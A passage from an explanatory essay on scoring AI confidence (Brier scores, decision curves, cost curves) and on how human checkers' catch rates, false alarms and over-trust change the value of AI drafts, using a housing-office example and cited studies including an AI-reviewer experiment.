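| 9 letters | 90% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| about 32 letters | 97% | 0.00 | −0.17 |

An evaluator who tested only at a 75% threshold would not detect the overconfidence, because no group's stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of 75%. Measuring accuracy would not reveal it either, since 82% of the drafts are right for both systems. The Brier score does reveal it, because it is worse for the overconfident system (0.132) than for the calibrated one (0.117).

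*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a test for this kind of failure. Acting on the cases a model selects is better than acting on none only if the event rate among those cases is above the threshold. Of the 800 drafts the office sent, exactly 90% were right, so it gained nothing. Acting on the selected cases is better than acting on all cases only if the event rate among the rejected ones is below the threshold.

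Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulated populations of 500,000 patients to study how miscalibration affects net benefit. Miscalibration generally lowered net benefit, but it did the least harm when the model separated patients well or the threshold was near the prevalence. Probabilities that were too extreme sometimes made a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one, while those too close to the average lowered net benefit but never made the model worse than those defaults. If a system must err in one direction, these results favour probabilities that are too close to the average.

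Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients estimated the chance that the tissue was benign, but its estimates were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. At thresholds up to 15%, the model was worse than assuming everyone had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming no one did. Recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match the observed rates, removed both problems.

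A model can also beat both defaults and still lose a good deal of net benefit because it is miscalibrated. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues therefore recommend checking the calibration of models that already look useful.

The Brier score depends on more than calibration. A system that gave all 1,000 drafts a confidence of 82% would be calibrated, like the forecaster who says 30% every morning, but it would score 0.148, worse than the overconfident system. The score also depends on how predictable the cases are. Even the best possible forecast for a fair coin toss, 50%, scores 0.25, so Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores from different populations.

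### The objection from clinical practice

An office with a 97% threshold would be better off with the system that always gives 82%, because it would write every letter by hand and lose nothing. The Brier score still ranks the overconfident system higher because its average includes offices that do better with that system. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, object to this sort of result in medicine.

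One example from Assel and colleagues concerns cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence. A highly specific test catches half of the cases and clears 95% of the other patients. A highly sensitive test catches 95% of the cases and clears half of the others. The table shows their results, with a recalculation by Flores and colleagues in the last column. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefits are better.

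| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score limited to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Most surgeons would want the sensitive test here, but the ordinary Brier score is much better for the specific one, and even treating no one scores better than the sensitive test. Assel and colleagues also tried a more lenient calculation, replacing each yes or no with the actual risk among patients who got that result, and the specific test still scored better. They also compared two models with errors in opposite directions. The one that underestimated risk had the better Brier score, although overestimating is safer when a missed case is so harmful.

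Assel and colleagues argued from such scenarios, and Zhu and colleagues later explained the results mathematically, tracing them to the Brier score's even weighting of c. The two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better at every threshold above that, which is four fifths of the range the Brier score averages over. That range includes thresholds at which a surgeon would operate only if spread was almost certain. Flores and colleagues therefore interpret the objection as being to averaging over cost ratios that no clinician would accept.

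Assel and colleagues oppose using Brier scores to decide whether clinicians should adopt a test, a narrower objection than their paper's title suggests. They use the scores in the early stages of building their own models, and they note that they had not examined versions that weigh the two errors differently.

### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues reply with one such version, which averages regret only over thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. For a range of 5–20%, an evaluator raises every stated probability below 5% to 5% and lowers every one above 20% to 20%. This discards no relevant information, because anyone with a threshold in the range would act the same way on 20% as on 90%. The evaluator then calculates the Brier score as usual, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides by b − a. The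 result is twice the average regret in the range. A similar procedure works for log loss.

The limited score ranks the sensitive test first, as the last column of the table shows, but its rankings don't always match those by net benefit at 5%. A surgeon with a 5% threshold would do better to treat everyone than to use the specific test, yet the limited score ranks the specific test higher because treating everyone does so badly near 20%. The average is for cases where the threshold is uncertain or differs between users.

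Which model performs best can depend on the range of thresholds considered. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model was the worst over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but within the recommended range its average regret was about 18% lower than that of the other models.

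Zhu and colleagues prefer weights that fade out gradually. The weights can peak, for example, at the threshold where a missed case is seven times as bad as a false alarm, and shrink on either side. Flores and colleagues object that clinicians can name the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds but can't easily say how quickly the weights should shrink. But with a firm lower limit of 5%, a threshold of 5.1% gets full weight and one of 4.9% gets none. Evaluators can address either problem by trying several sets of weights and reporting whether the ranking changes.

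Prevalence may also be uncertain if a hospital's patients differ from those in the study. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adapts log loss to average over ranges of both costs and prevalences. For a general-purpose AI model, with users from party planners to lawyers, the plausible range of costs may be so wide that limiting the average to that range changes the score little. Separate scores for each kind of use would then be more useful to a buyer.

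### Decision curves and cost curves

Computer scientists developed their own plots for uncertain costs, apparently with little contact with medicine. A cost curve shows expected loss, so lower is better, and zero means perfect decisions, whereas on a decision curve it means treating no one. In 2011, *Brier Curves*, by Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, introduced the version closest to decision curves. That version has c on the horizontal axis, and the area under its curve is the Brier score.

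Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, show that Brier curves and decision curves have the same horizontal axis and that, at any one threshold, the same model is best on both. The curves differ in how they scale improvements at different thresholds. In one example, for every 100 cases, a model correctly classifies ten more positives than its rival at a threshold of 10%, and ten more negatives at a threshold of 90%. The improvement on the Brier curve is the same at both thresholds, but the improvement in net benefit is 0.10 at the first and 0.90 at the second. This is because net benefit is measured in true positives, and at a 90% threshold avoiding one false positive is worth nine true positives.

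Millard and Flach conclude that only differences in Brier loss are comparable across thresholds, but this depends on what varies between users. Flores and colleagues have in mind patients who agree on how bad an untreated cancer is but disagree about the side effects of treatment, and regret is a sensible unit for them. In the housing example, a saved letter may be worth the same to every office, while the harm of a wrong letter varies. Saved letters are then the natural unit, and the office with the 97% threshold loses 0.17 to overconfidence, more than half of the 0.30 lost by the office with the 90% threshold. Measured in regret, its loss is only a sixth of the other office's. Averaging regret would therefore understate how much overconfidence harms the most cautious offices.

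Cost curves also separate the loss caused by miscalibration from the rest of a model's loss. One curve shows the loss if users take the stated probabilities at face value. A second, the lower envelope, shows the loss if they knew the best cut-off for each value of c. The gap between the two is the loss from miscalibration. For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model that underestimated risk, Van Calster and colleagues found that a surgeon with a 10% threshold would have had the lowest loss with a cut-off of 6%. A surgeon who took the model's probabilities at face value would have used 10%. Millard and Flach suggest adding the equivalent line to decision curves, to show how much a model could gain from recalibration alone.

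### Which measures researchers report

Few machine learning papers use any of these scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to analyze 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers with yes-or-no classifiers, about 56% at ICML (general machine learning), 61% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) and 34% at CHIL (health) reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Repeating the analysis with a larger model gave similar results, but the researchers checked only a handful of papers themselves.

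The most common measure at CHIL was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which 79% of the papers reported. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Because it depends only on the ranking, the overconfident and calibrated systems in the housing example would get the same AUC. That is a drawback unless only the ranking matters, as when a hospital must choose the ten patients who most need its ten intensive care beds.

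In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found that in a cancer example the F1 score ranked the more specific test higher, although doctors would want the more sensitive one. The Brier score had given a similar result.

The survey covers yes-or-no predictions, not the open-ended answers that chatbots give. Evaluators can apply the same scores to a chatbot if it gives a probability that each answer is right, because whether an answer is right is a yes-or-no question.

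## How does a checker change what an answer is worth?

In the example of the overconfident system, the housing office sent some drafts unread, so every wrong one did its full harm. If a clerk reads the drafts first, some of the errors lead only to the work of correcting them. The average loss from an error and the choice between systems X and Y then depend on the checker as well as the error.

### The price of a checked answer

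The calculation needs six quantities. The values here are invented, like the two systems.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Value of a right answer | 1 |
| L | Harm of an escaped error | 10 |
| r | Repair cost of a caught error | 0.5 |
| v | Checking cost per answer | 0.1 |
| a | Cost of an abstention | 0 |
| s | Catch rate | varies |

The unit is the work of writing one letter, and the baseline is a clerk writing the reply by hand. A correct draft saves that work, so b is 1. If the system abstains, the clerk writes the letter as usual, so a is 0. If the clerk catches an error, they still write the letter themselves and lose another half a letter's work sorting out the mistake. An error the clerk misses leaves the office and its tenant worse off than a handwritten reply would have, by the equivalent of ten letters' work.

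The checker catches a share s of the wrong answers, at a cost of r each, and misses the others, at a cost of L each. The error cost after checking, E, is the average:

E = s × r + (1 − s) × L

An answer that has a probability p of being right is therefore worth:

p × b − (1 − p) × E − v

Other papers contain parts of this formula, though apparently none contains all of it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) likewise assigns a higher penalty to a defect that ships than to one the worker finds, and adds the time spent checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) combines a detection rate with the costs of checking and redoing the work.

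The clerk has 1,000 drafts to read from X but 870 from Y, which abstains on the other 130 letters. X therefore scores 920 − 80E − 100, and Y scores 850 − 20E − 87.

| Catch rate | Error cost after checking | System X | System Y | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 780 | 753 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.98 | 742 | 744 | 54% |
| 90% | 1.45 | 704 | 734 | 63% |
| 50% | 5.25 | 400 | 658 | 86% |
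| 0% | 10.00 | 20 | 563 | 92% |

With a perfect checker, X is better by 27 letters. Y overtakes X when the catch rate falls below about 95%, and is far ahead if the checker misses half the errors. Each percentage point lost from the catch rate lowers X's net benefit by 7.6 letters and Y's by only 1.9, because X makes four times as many errors.

An office that switches from Y to X gains 70 right drafts but spends 13 letters' worth of extra time reading. The remaining gain of 57 letters has to offset 60 more errors, so X is better only if the average loss per error after checking is less than 0.95 letters. At a catch rate of 50%, Y is better whenever the loss from an escaped error, L, is greater than the work of writing 1.4 letters. That threshold rises to 5 letters at a 90% catch rate and about 45 at 99%. Nobody knows the exact value of L, but at a 50% catch rate the office can choose Y as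 long as L is above 1.4 letters.

If tenants suffer while they wait for a clerk, abstaining does harm and a is above 0. At a 50% catch rate, X becomes the better system once the harm from each abstention equals the value of about two letters. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even point for yes-or-no classifiers, which is the cost of human review below which handing over the uncertain cases is worthwhile.

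Researchers often assume that reviewers catch every error, as in the top row of the table. *BatteryLake* (2026), for example, describes a database of battery tests in which an AI extracts the details and people review the low-confidence entries. Its formula for the remaining errors assumes that the reviewers are always right, so it counts only errors in entries that nobody reviewed. For X, where a clerk reads every draft, the same assumption would predict no wrong letters, whereas a catch rate of 50% would leave 40.

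### How sure should a system be before it answers?

Answering is better than abstaining when the value of the checked answer is above −a. Rearranging gives the lowest confidence at which the system should answer:

p > (E + v − a)/(b + E)

The last column of the table shows how confident the system should be before it offers a draft. With a perfect checker, the threshold is 40%, so the system should offer some drafts that are more likely to be wrong than right, because a bad draft wastes only a little of the clerk's time and a good one saves writing a whole letter. If the checker catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 86%. There is therefore no single correct level of caution for a model whose users differ in how well they check its work.

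The version without a checker is much older. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. *Odds Law* (2026) states Chow's rule as answering when the expected loss from an error is below the loss from abstaining. A wrong draft that goes out unread is 11 letters worse than a right one, and an abstention is one letter worse than a right one, so the system should answer if the chance of error is below 1 in 11, which makes the threshold 91%. The table gives 92% for a catch rate of zero because it still deducts for the check, even though the check catches nothing. A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers also sets such a threshold through the size of the deduction.

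Repairs can take less time than in the example. If correcting a bad draft took half as long as writing a new letter, a caught error would save half the time needed to write a letter, and r would be −0.5. With a perfect checker, the system should then never abstain, because even its wrong drafts would be useful. Similarly, code with one bug can be a better starting point for a programmer than an empty file.

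### Is the check worth making?

Reading a draft costs 0.1 and saves 9.5 if the clerk catches an error, which is the difference between L and r. Checking is therefore better than sending the draft unread when:

(1 − p) × s × (L − r) > v

At a catch rate of 50%, this holds for any draft with more than a 2.1% chance of being wrong. X's drafts are wrong 8% of the time, and reading them raises its score from 120 to 400. Y's drafts are wrong 2.3% of the time, and reading all 870 raises its score only from 650 to 658. An office using Y could reasonably stop checking and use the time for something else.

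Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Reviewing an entry is better than accepting it immediately if the probability that it is right is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. If r_H is 1% and a review costs a hundredth as much as an error, people should review every entry that is less than 98% likely to be right.

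The two rules make different assumptions about the reviewer. Under Lonkar's rule, reviewed entries are equally reliable for a given r_H, whichever system produced them. This might be true if the reviewer reads each amount afresh from the scanned page. With a fixed catch rate, a system that makes a quarter as many errors also leaves a quarter as many after review. A fixed rate seems to better describe a clerk who skims a letter for anything odd.

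The answering threshold and the checking rule together divide the drafts into three groups. At a catch rate of 50%, the clerk should write the letter by hand if the draft is less than 86% likely to be right, read the draft if it is between 86% and 98% likely to be right, and send it unread above 98%. With a perfect checker, drafts that are between 40% and 99% likely to be right are worth reading. Below a catch rate of about 12%, no draft is worth reading.

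*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for a quick, unreliable check that can be followed by a slow, dependable one. The best policy is to accept answers that score high on the quick check, reject those that score low, and use the slow check only for those in between. This middle range depends on separate penalties for accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

Skipping checks is safe only if the stated confidence is accurate. The overconfident system in the earlier example assigned 99% confidence to drafts that were right 96% of the time. An office that trusted that figure would send those drafts unread, even though checking them would have been worth nearly twice its cost at a 50% catch rate.

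Checking can also take so much work that the system isn't worth having. Ahuja argues that a tool is worth using even when every output is reviewed if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as when extracting a fee from a fund document, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. In the housing example, when every draft is read and the catch rate is 50%, X is worth using only if reading a draft takes less than half as long as writing a letter.

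### Right answers that the checker rejects

The formula so far assumes that the clerk never rejects a right answer. Let w be the share of right answers that the clerk rejects. If the clerk then writes the letter by hand and wastes the same half-letter as with a real error, the value of a right answer falls from b to (1 − w) × b − w × r. If w is 5%, X loses 69 letters and Y loses 64.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) sets a limit on false alarms in its model of an organisation whose staff have relied on an automated checker and lost practice. When that checker first fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors if they may reject 5% of good work, and 50.6% if they may reject 20%.

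Applying those rates to the housing office shows whether the stricter standard is worth it:

| | 21.5% caught, 5% wrongly rejected | 50.6% caught, 20% wrongly rejected | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 114 | 129 | 120 |
| System Y | 540 | 404 | 650 |

A stricter checker helps slightly with X but does a lot of damage with Y, because Y has few errors to catch and the checker will wrongly reject more of its 850 good drafts. Neither kind of check is worth making on Y.

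Checking is a diagnostic test for errors. Catching an error is a true positive worth L − r, rejecting a correct draft is a false positive that loses b + r, and the time spent reading is the test harm. The clerk should reject a draft when the probability that it is wrong exceeds (b + r)/(b + L), which is about 14% here. The decision curves used for biopsies would also work for comparing checkers.

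Ignoring wrongful rejection can also distort an estimate of the catch rate. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A case counted as right only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. From this net gain of one case over the AI alone, they infer that the clinician detected 9% of the AI's errors. But their formula assumes that the clinician kept all 14 of the AI's right answers. If the clinician had changed two of them to wrong answers, the same results would imply a catch rate of about 28%. With so few cases, neither figure is good evidence about clinicians in general.

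Lonkar therefore wants evaluators to count separately the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change unnecessarily, and the cases they pass on unresolved. Without the third count, evaluators can't distinguish reviewers who check carefully from those who are suspicious of every output. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure any of these.

### Errors that are harder to catch

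A single catch rate also doesn't show that some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose 70 of X's 80 errors are obvious, such as garbled sentences, and 10 are subtle, such as a plausible but wrong date. All 20 of Y's errors are subtle, because Y abstained whenever something looked odd. The clerk catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

X now leaves 15 uncaught errors and Y leaves 16. X is better, with a score of 638 to Y's 601. An evaluator who pooled the errors would find that the clerk caught 69 out of 100. Applying that rate to both systems would put Y ahead by 150 letters. To compare the systems fairly, the evaluator has to measure the catch rate separately for each system or each type of error.

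The pooled figure is also misleading if the errors people miss are the worst ones. Suppose half of all errors are misspelt street names, which each do 1 letter's worth of harm and are caught by the clerk 90% of the time. The other half are wrong hearing dates, which each do 19 letters' worth of harm and are caught 10% of the time. The average harm is still 10 and the average catch rate is still 50%, as in the original example, but the escaped harm per error is 8.6 instead of 5 because 90% of the escaped errors are wrong dates. Calculating E separately for each type of error, then taking an average weighted by how common each type is, corrects the problem.

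A simulation of food aid in the United States shows how much the benefit of checking can depend on the mix of errors. Under a 2025 law, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI that reads case files and flags possible mistakes for a reviewer to confirm before the state pays. In the main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, such as wages that a caseworker mistyped from a payslip, and reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors they look at. Together they can fix 64% of visible errors, but none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

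Of the 27 jurisdictions that start with error rates of 6% or more, this arrangement brings 19 below 6%. The number drops to 14 if Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI can detect fewer types of error, and rises to 27 if he assumes that it can also detect unreported information. No other assumption changed the results for AI flags as much. The detection rates are guesses, since nobody has tested such a system on real case files, but the records of errors are real and come from federally required case reviews by state auditors.

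### When there isn't time to check everything

Checking capacity is often limited. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) adapts net benefit to a related problem, a limit on how many patients can receive the treatment. A hospital with three free intensive care beds cannot admit everyone a model selects, so it obtains less than the model's full net benefit. Singh and colleagues call the amount it obtains the "realized net benefit". If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the loss, but each false positive in a converted bed subtracts more from the net benefit. Paying checkers overtime would have much the same effect.

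*Decision Curve Analysis for Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2026) limits the amount of reviewing. Its models predict which patients will leave intensive care the next day, so that staff can find people to enrol. Each flagged chart takes 15 minutes to review, and each approach to an eligible patient takes an hour. The analysis excludes any threshold that would require more than 480 minutes a day or more charts than the staff can review, so the policy that looks best on the decision curve may be unavailable.

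Suppose the housing office can read only 300 drafts, chosen at random, and sends the others unread. This lowers X's score more than Y's because X depends more on checking. At a catch rate of 50%, X's score falls from 400 to 204, while Y's falls from 658 to 653.

X would do better if its stated confidence showed which drafts were likely to be wrong. Suppose it marks 300 drafts as doubtful, and these contain 60 of its 80 errors. If the clerks read those 300 and send the rest unread, X scores 375, nearly as much as if they read all 1,000. But only 80% of the doubtful drafts are right, below the 86% needed to make a draft worth reading. If the clerks have time to write those 300 letters themselves instead, the score rises to 480. Using the 300 checks on the remaining drafts adds about 11 more.

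With these prices, a check adds most for drafts that are about 91% likely to be right, where sending the draft unread and discarding it would be equally good. Drafts less likely to be right are better discarded, and those more likely to be right seldom need a check. So the drafts most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth checking. The usual advice to start with the least certain cases is right when discarding a draft isn't an option.

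Chohlas-Wood's simulation also shows that reviewers do better when they are told where to look. Many states already use statistical models to pick out risky cases, but the models don't identify what is wrong, so reviewers have to search. When reviewers instead checked AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the unflagged cases, 26 of the 27 jurisdictions got below the limit. In the median jurisdiction where both methods succeeded, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much. The assumptions favour the flags, since checking one takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. But the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried.

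Abstentions also take staff time, usually from the same people who check the drafts. At a 50% catch rate, reading X's drafts and dealing with the caught errors takes as long as writing 160 letters. Using Y takes as long as writing 232, including the 130 it leaves to the clerks. An office with time for only 160 could still use Y if it didn't read Y's drafts. That would cut the work to 130 letters and lower the score only to 650.

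Before testing, Lonkar would set a cap on the share of cases or hours that reviewers can handle and a maximum rate for each serious type of error. If no confidence threshold meets all of these limits, the system isn't fit to process documents automatically, and the evaluator should not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

### From team scores to fallible checkers

Bansal and colleagues used a simpler model in 2020, and their 75% threshold is one case of a general rule. Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses β points and solving a case by hand costs λ points. A person who is right with probability h when working alone should accept the AI's recommendation when its confidence is at least:

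h − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs, this is the answering threshold above with E = β, v = 0 and a = −(1 − λ). The abstention cost a is negative because solving a case by hand earns points on this scale. There is no catch rate because the person never inspects a recommendation. With λ at half a point, raising the penalty β for a mistake from 1 point to 5 moves the threshold from 75% to about 92%.

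Bansal and colleagues tried two types of model on six datasets. Training for the team's score raised the expected score in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the points actually earned rose in only three comparisons, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight on real data about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths.

They suspected that the training procedure was getting stuck, so they cut the datasets down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best simple classifier, but the mismatch remained. The experiments therefore support judging an AI by the team's results much more strongly than they support training one this way.

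In other results, such an AI helped more when the person made mistakes. On credit data from the company FICO, a team using an ordinary classifier with 73% accuracy had an expected score of 0.487, below the 0.5 that a person who never errs would score alone. A classifier trained for the team's score was always uncertain and left every case to the person. When the simulated person was right only 80% of the time, the same training raised the expected score by 0.133, ten times as much as with a perfect person. On most datasets, the improvement shrank as the penalty for mistakes increased.

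Later work has changed who decides and what the person can do. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's system, a small language model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence is low, and the system itself passes the case to a human expert if it is still too uncertain. Their objective adds up the errors in the answers given, the computing cost and a penalty for each case passed to the expert, but it does not include the expert's mistakes.

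Huang and colleagues allow for those mistakes. In their model, a worker can inspect the AI's output, detect some of the errors and redo the work, possibly getting it wrong again. They note that research on when an AI should hand over a case typically assumes that human accuracy is fixed and that workers don't choose their level of effort. Workers in their model do choose, so a more capable AI can lead a poor checker to delegate work they would have done better themselves.

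## What happens when checkers decide how hard to look?

In the housing office example, we have assumed so far that the clerk catches the same share of errors however often the system makes them. But a clerk who has just read 200 letters without finding a mistake has less reason to read the next one closely than a clerk who keeps finding them. If checkers adjust their effort in this way, the share of errors they catch depends on how often the AI makes them, so an evaluator can't assume that a catch rate measured with one system will hold for another.

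### When to stop looking

Lijo treats checking as a search, using mathematics that Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error and the reader looks steadily, with no idea where it is. The chance of finding it within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

Here k is the average time it takes to find an error. If k is 5 minutes, the reader catches 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so the reader finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

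A caught error takes R minutes to repair, and an escaped one costs c minutes later on, so finding an error saves c − R. Suppose that, after some reading, a share x of the drafts still contains an unfound error. One more minute per draft finds an error in about x/k of them and saves x/k × (c − R) minutes on average. Reading on is worthwhile as long as this is more than the minute it takes, so the reader should stop when:

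x = k/(c − R)

Lijo's example has k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which gives 0.85%. If the AI makes errors less often than that, checking isn't worth starting. If it makes them more often, the reader should continue until only 0.85% of drafts contain an unfound error, and that is the share that escapes. Lijo's formulas give these results for different AI systems:

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft, in minutes |
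|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 8.5 | 22.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The combined burden of checking, repairs and harm from escaped errors falls steadily as the AI improves. But as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the whole improvement comes from time saved, because the number of escaped errors doesn't change until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

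The catch rate falls from 96% to 15% over the same range, although the reader is equally skilled and conscientious throughout. An evaluator who measured a 92% catch rate on an AI with a 10% error rate, and assumed the same catch rate for an AI with a 2% error rate, would predict 1.7 escaped errors per 1,000 drafts, whereas the model predicts 8.5.

The same reasoning changes the comparison between systems X and Y. Earlier, reading a draft took a tenth of the work of writing a letter and caught half the errors. If the clerk's search follows Lijo's curve and the clerk fully weighs the harm to tenants, they should spend about 2.4 times as long as that on each of X's drafts and 0.6 times as long on each of Y's. They would then catch 81% of X's errors and 34% of Y's, so 15 of X's errors would escape instead of 40, and 13 of Y's instead of 10. Y is still better, by 662 to 496, mainly because its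 drafts need less reading.

A developer who wants fewer errors to escape can make them easier to find, for example by having the AI cite its sources. At a 10% error rate, cutting k from 5 minutes to 2.5 halves the number of escaped errors and shortens the check from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Halving the error rate instead saves about 3.5 minutes of checking but leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged.

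An office can't know an AI's error rate without checking some of its work, so it needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. In general, the number of error-free audits required is about three divided by the error rate the office wants to rule out.

### How much depends on the search curve?

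The escape rate is constant because the curve is exponential, and real searches may follow a different curve. Lijo tried one curve where the chance of finding an error in the next minute falls as the search goes on, and another where it rises. With both, the escape rate changed as the AI improved.

The basic model also assumes that the reader decides in advance how long to spend and reads for the full time. A reader who stops at the first error lets slightly more errors through when the AI is better: 0.60% of drafts at a 30% error rate, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. If this reader finds no error, they stop checking once the chance that the draft still contains one falls to 0.85%. With a poor AI, the reader finds an error in many drafts before reaching that point.

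More worryingly, k may rise as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so very accurate output can take longer to verify. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% but the average time to find an error doubles to 10 minutes. By Lijo's formula, twice as many wrong letters would then reach tenants, 17 per 1,000 drafts. The total cost would still fall from 18.3 minutes to 11.9, so the better AI would be worth having.

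Lijo also leaves out false alarms and drafts with several errors, and assumes every repair succeeds. False alarms would make the work take longer without changing how many errors escape.

### The cost of over-trust

The reader in this model knows the AI's error rate, but a reader who over-trusts the AI believes the rate is lower than it is. If a reader thinks the rate is 1% when it is 10%, they spend 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3 and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5.

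The loss has a simple formula. A reader who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m stops looking k × ln m minutes too early. The share of errors that escape is then m times k/(c − R), and since each extra one costs c − R, the added harm is (m − 1) × k. Subtracting the time saved gives the net loss per draft:

k × (m − 1 − ln m)

With k at 5 minutes and m at 10, the reader saves 11.5 minutes of checking and causes 45 minutes of extra harm, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reader who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes 11.5 minutes but prevents 4.5 minutes of harm, so the net loss is only 7 minutes. A manager who times the work and never audits the results would still prefer the reader who trusts too much. (The formula applies as long as both the mistaken reader and a well-informed one would do some checking. If over-trust stops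 the reader from checking at all, the loss is smaller than the formula gives.)

These amounts also depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that the direction holds for any search curve. Believing that the error rate is lower never makes a rational reader check longer or miss fewer errors.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show that over-trust can make people less productive with an AI than without one. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project takes time to set up, and the worker chooses how long to spend reviewing and correcting the AI's attempt. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

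Suppose setting up a project takes four hours, and an hour of review fixes a failed attempt 63% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Qi and Wang's. A worker with 1,000 hours and an AI that contributes nothing does best by taking on 168 projects, of which 144 succeed. If the AI succeeds half the time, a worker who knows this can complete 163 projects successfully. A worker who believes the same AI succeeds 80% of the time will skip the review and take on 250 projects, of which 125 succeed.

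Qi and Wang prove that a better AI never hurts a worker with accurate beliefs about it. If the worker trusts the AI too little, the gains are slower but don't reverse. If the worker overtrusts it enough, some improvements in the AI lower output, because the worker cuts back on review more than the improvement justifies. Failed projects in this model earn nothing but do no damage, so the model understates the harm from over-trust in settings where missed errors cause damage.

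### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It received short briefs, each with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports that the companies filed after the model's training data were collected, so the model could not have memorised them. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with transposed digits.

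The reviewer could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking the whole brief took nine lookups, which counted as 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

In the main test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it caught all 12. When he gave it a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. Nine wrong figures got through, or 22.5% of the briefs (95% confidence interval 10% to 35%). Using the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm.

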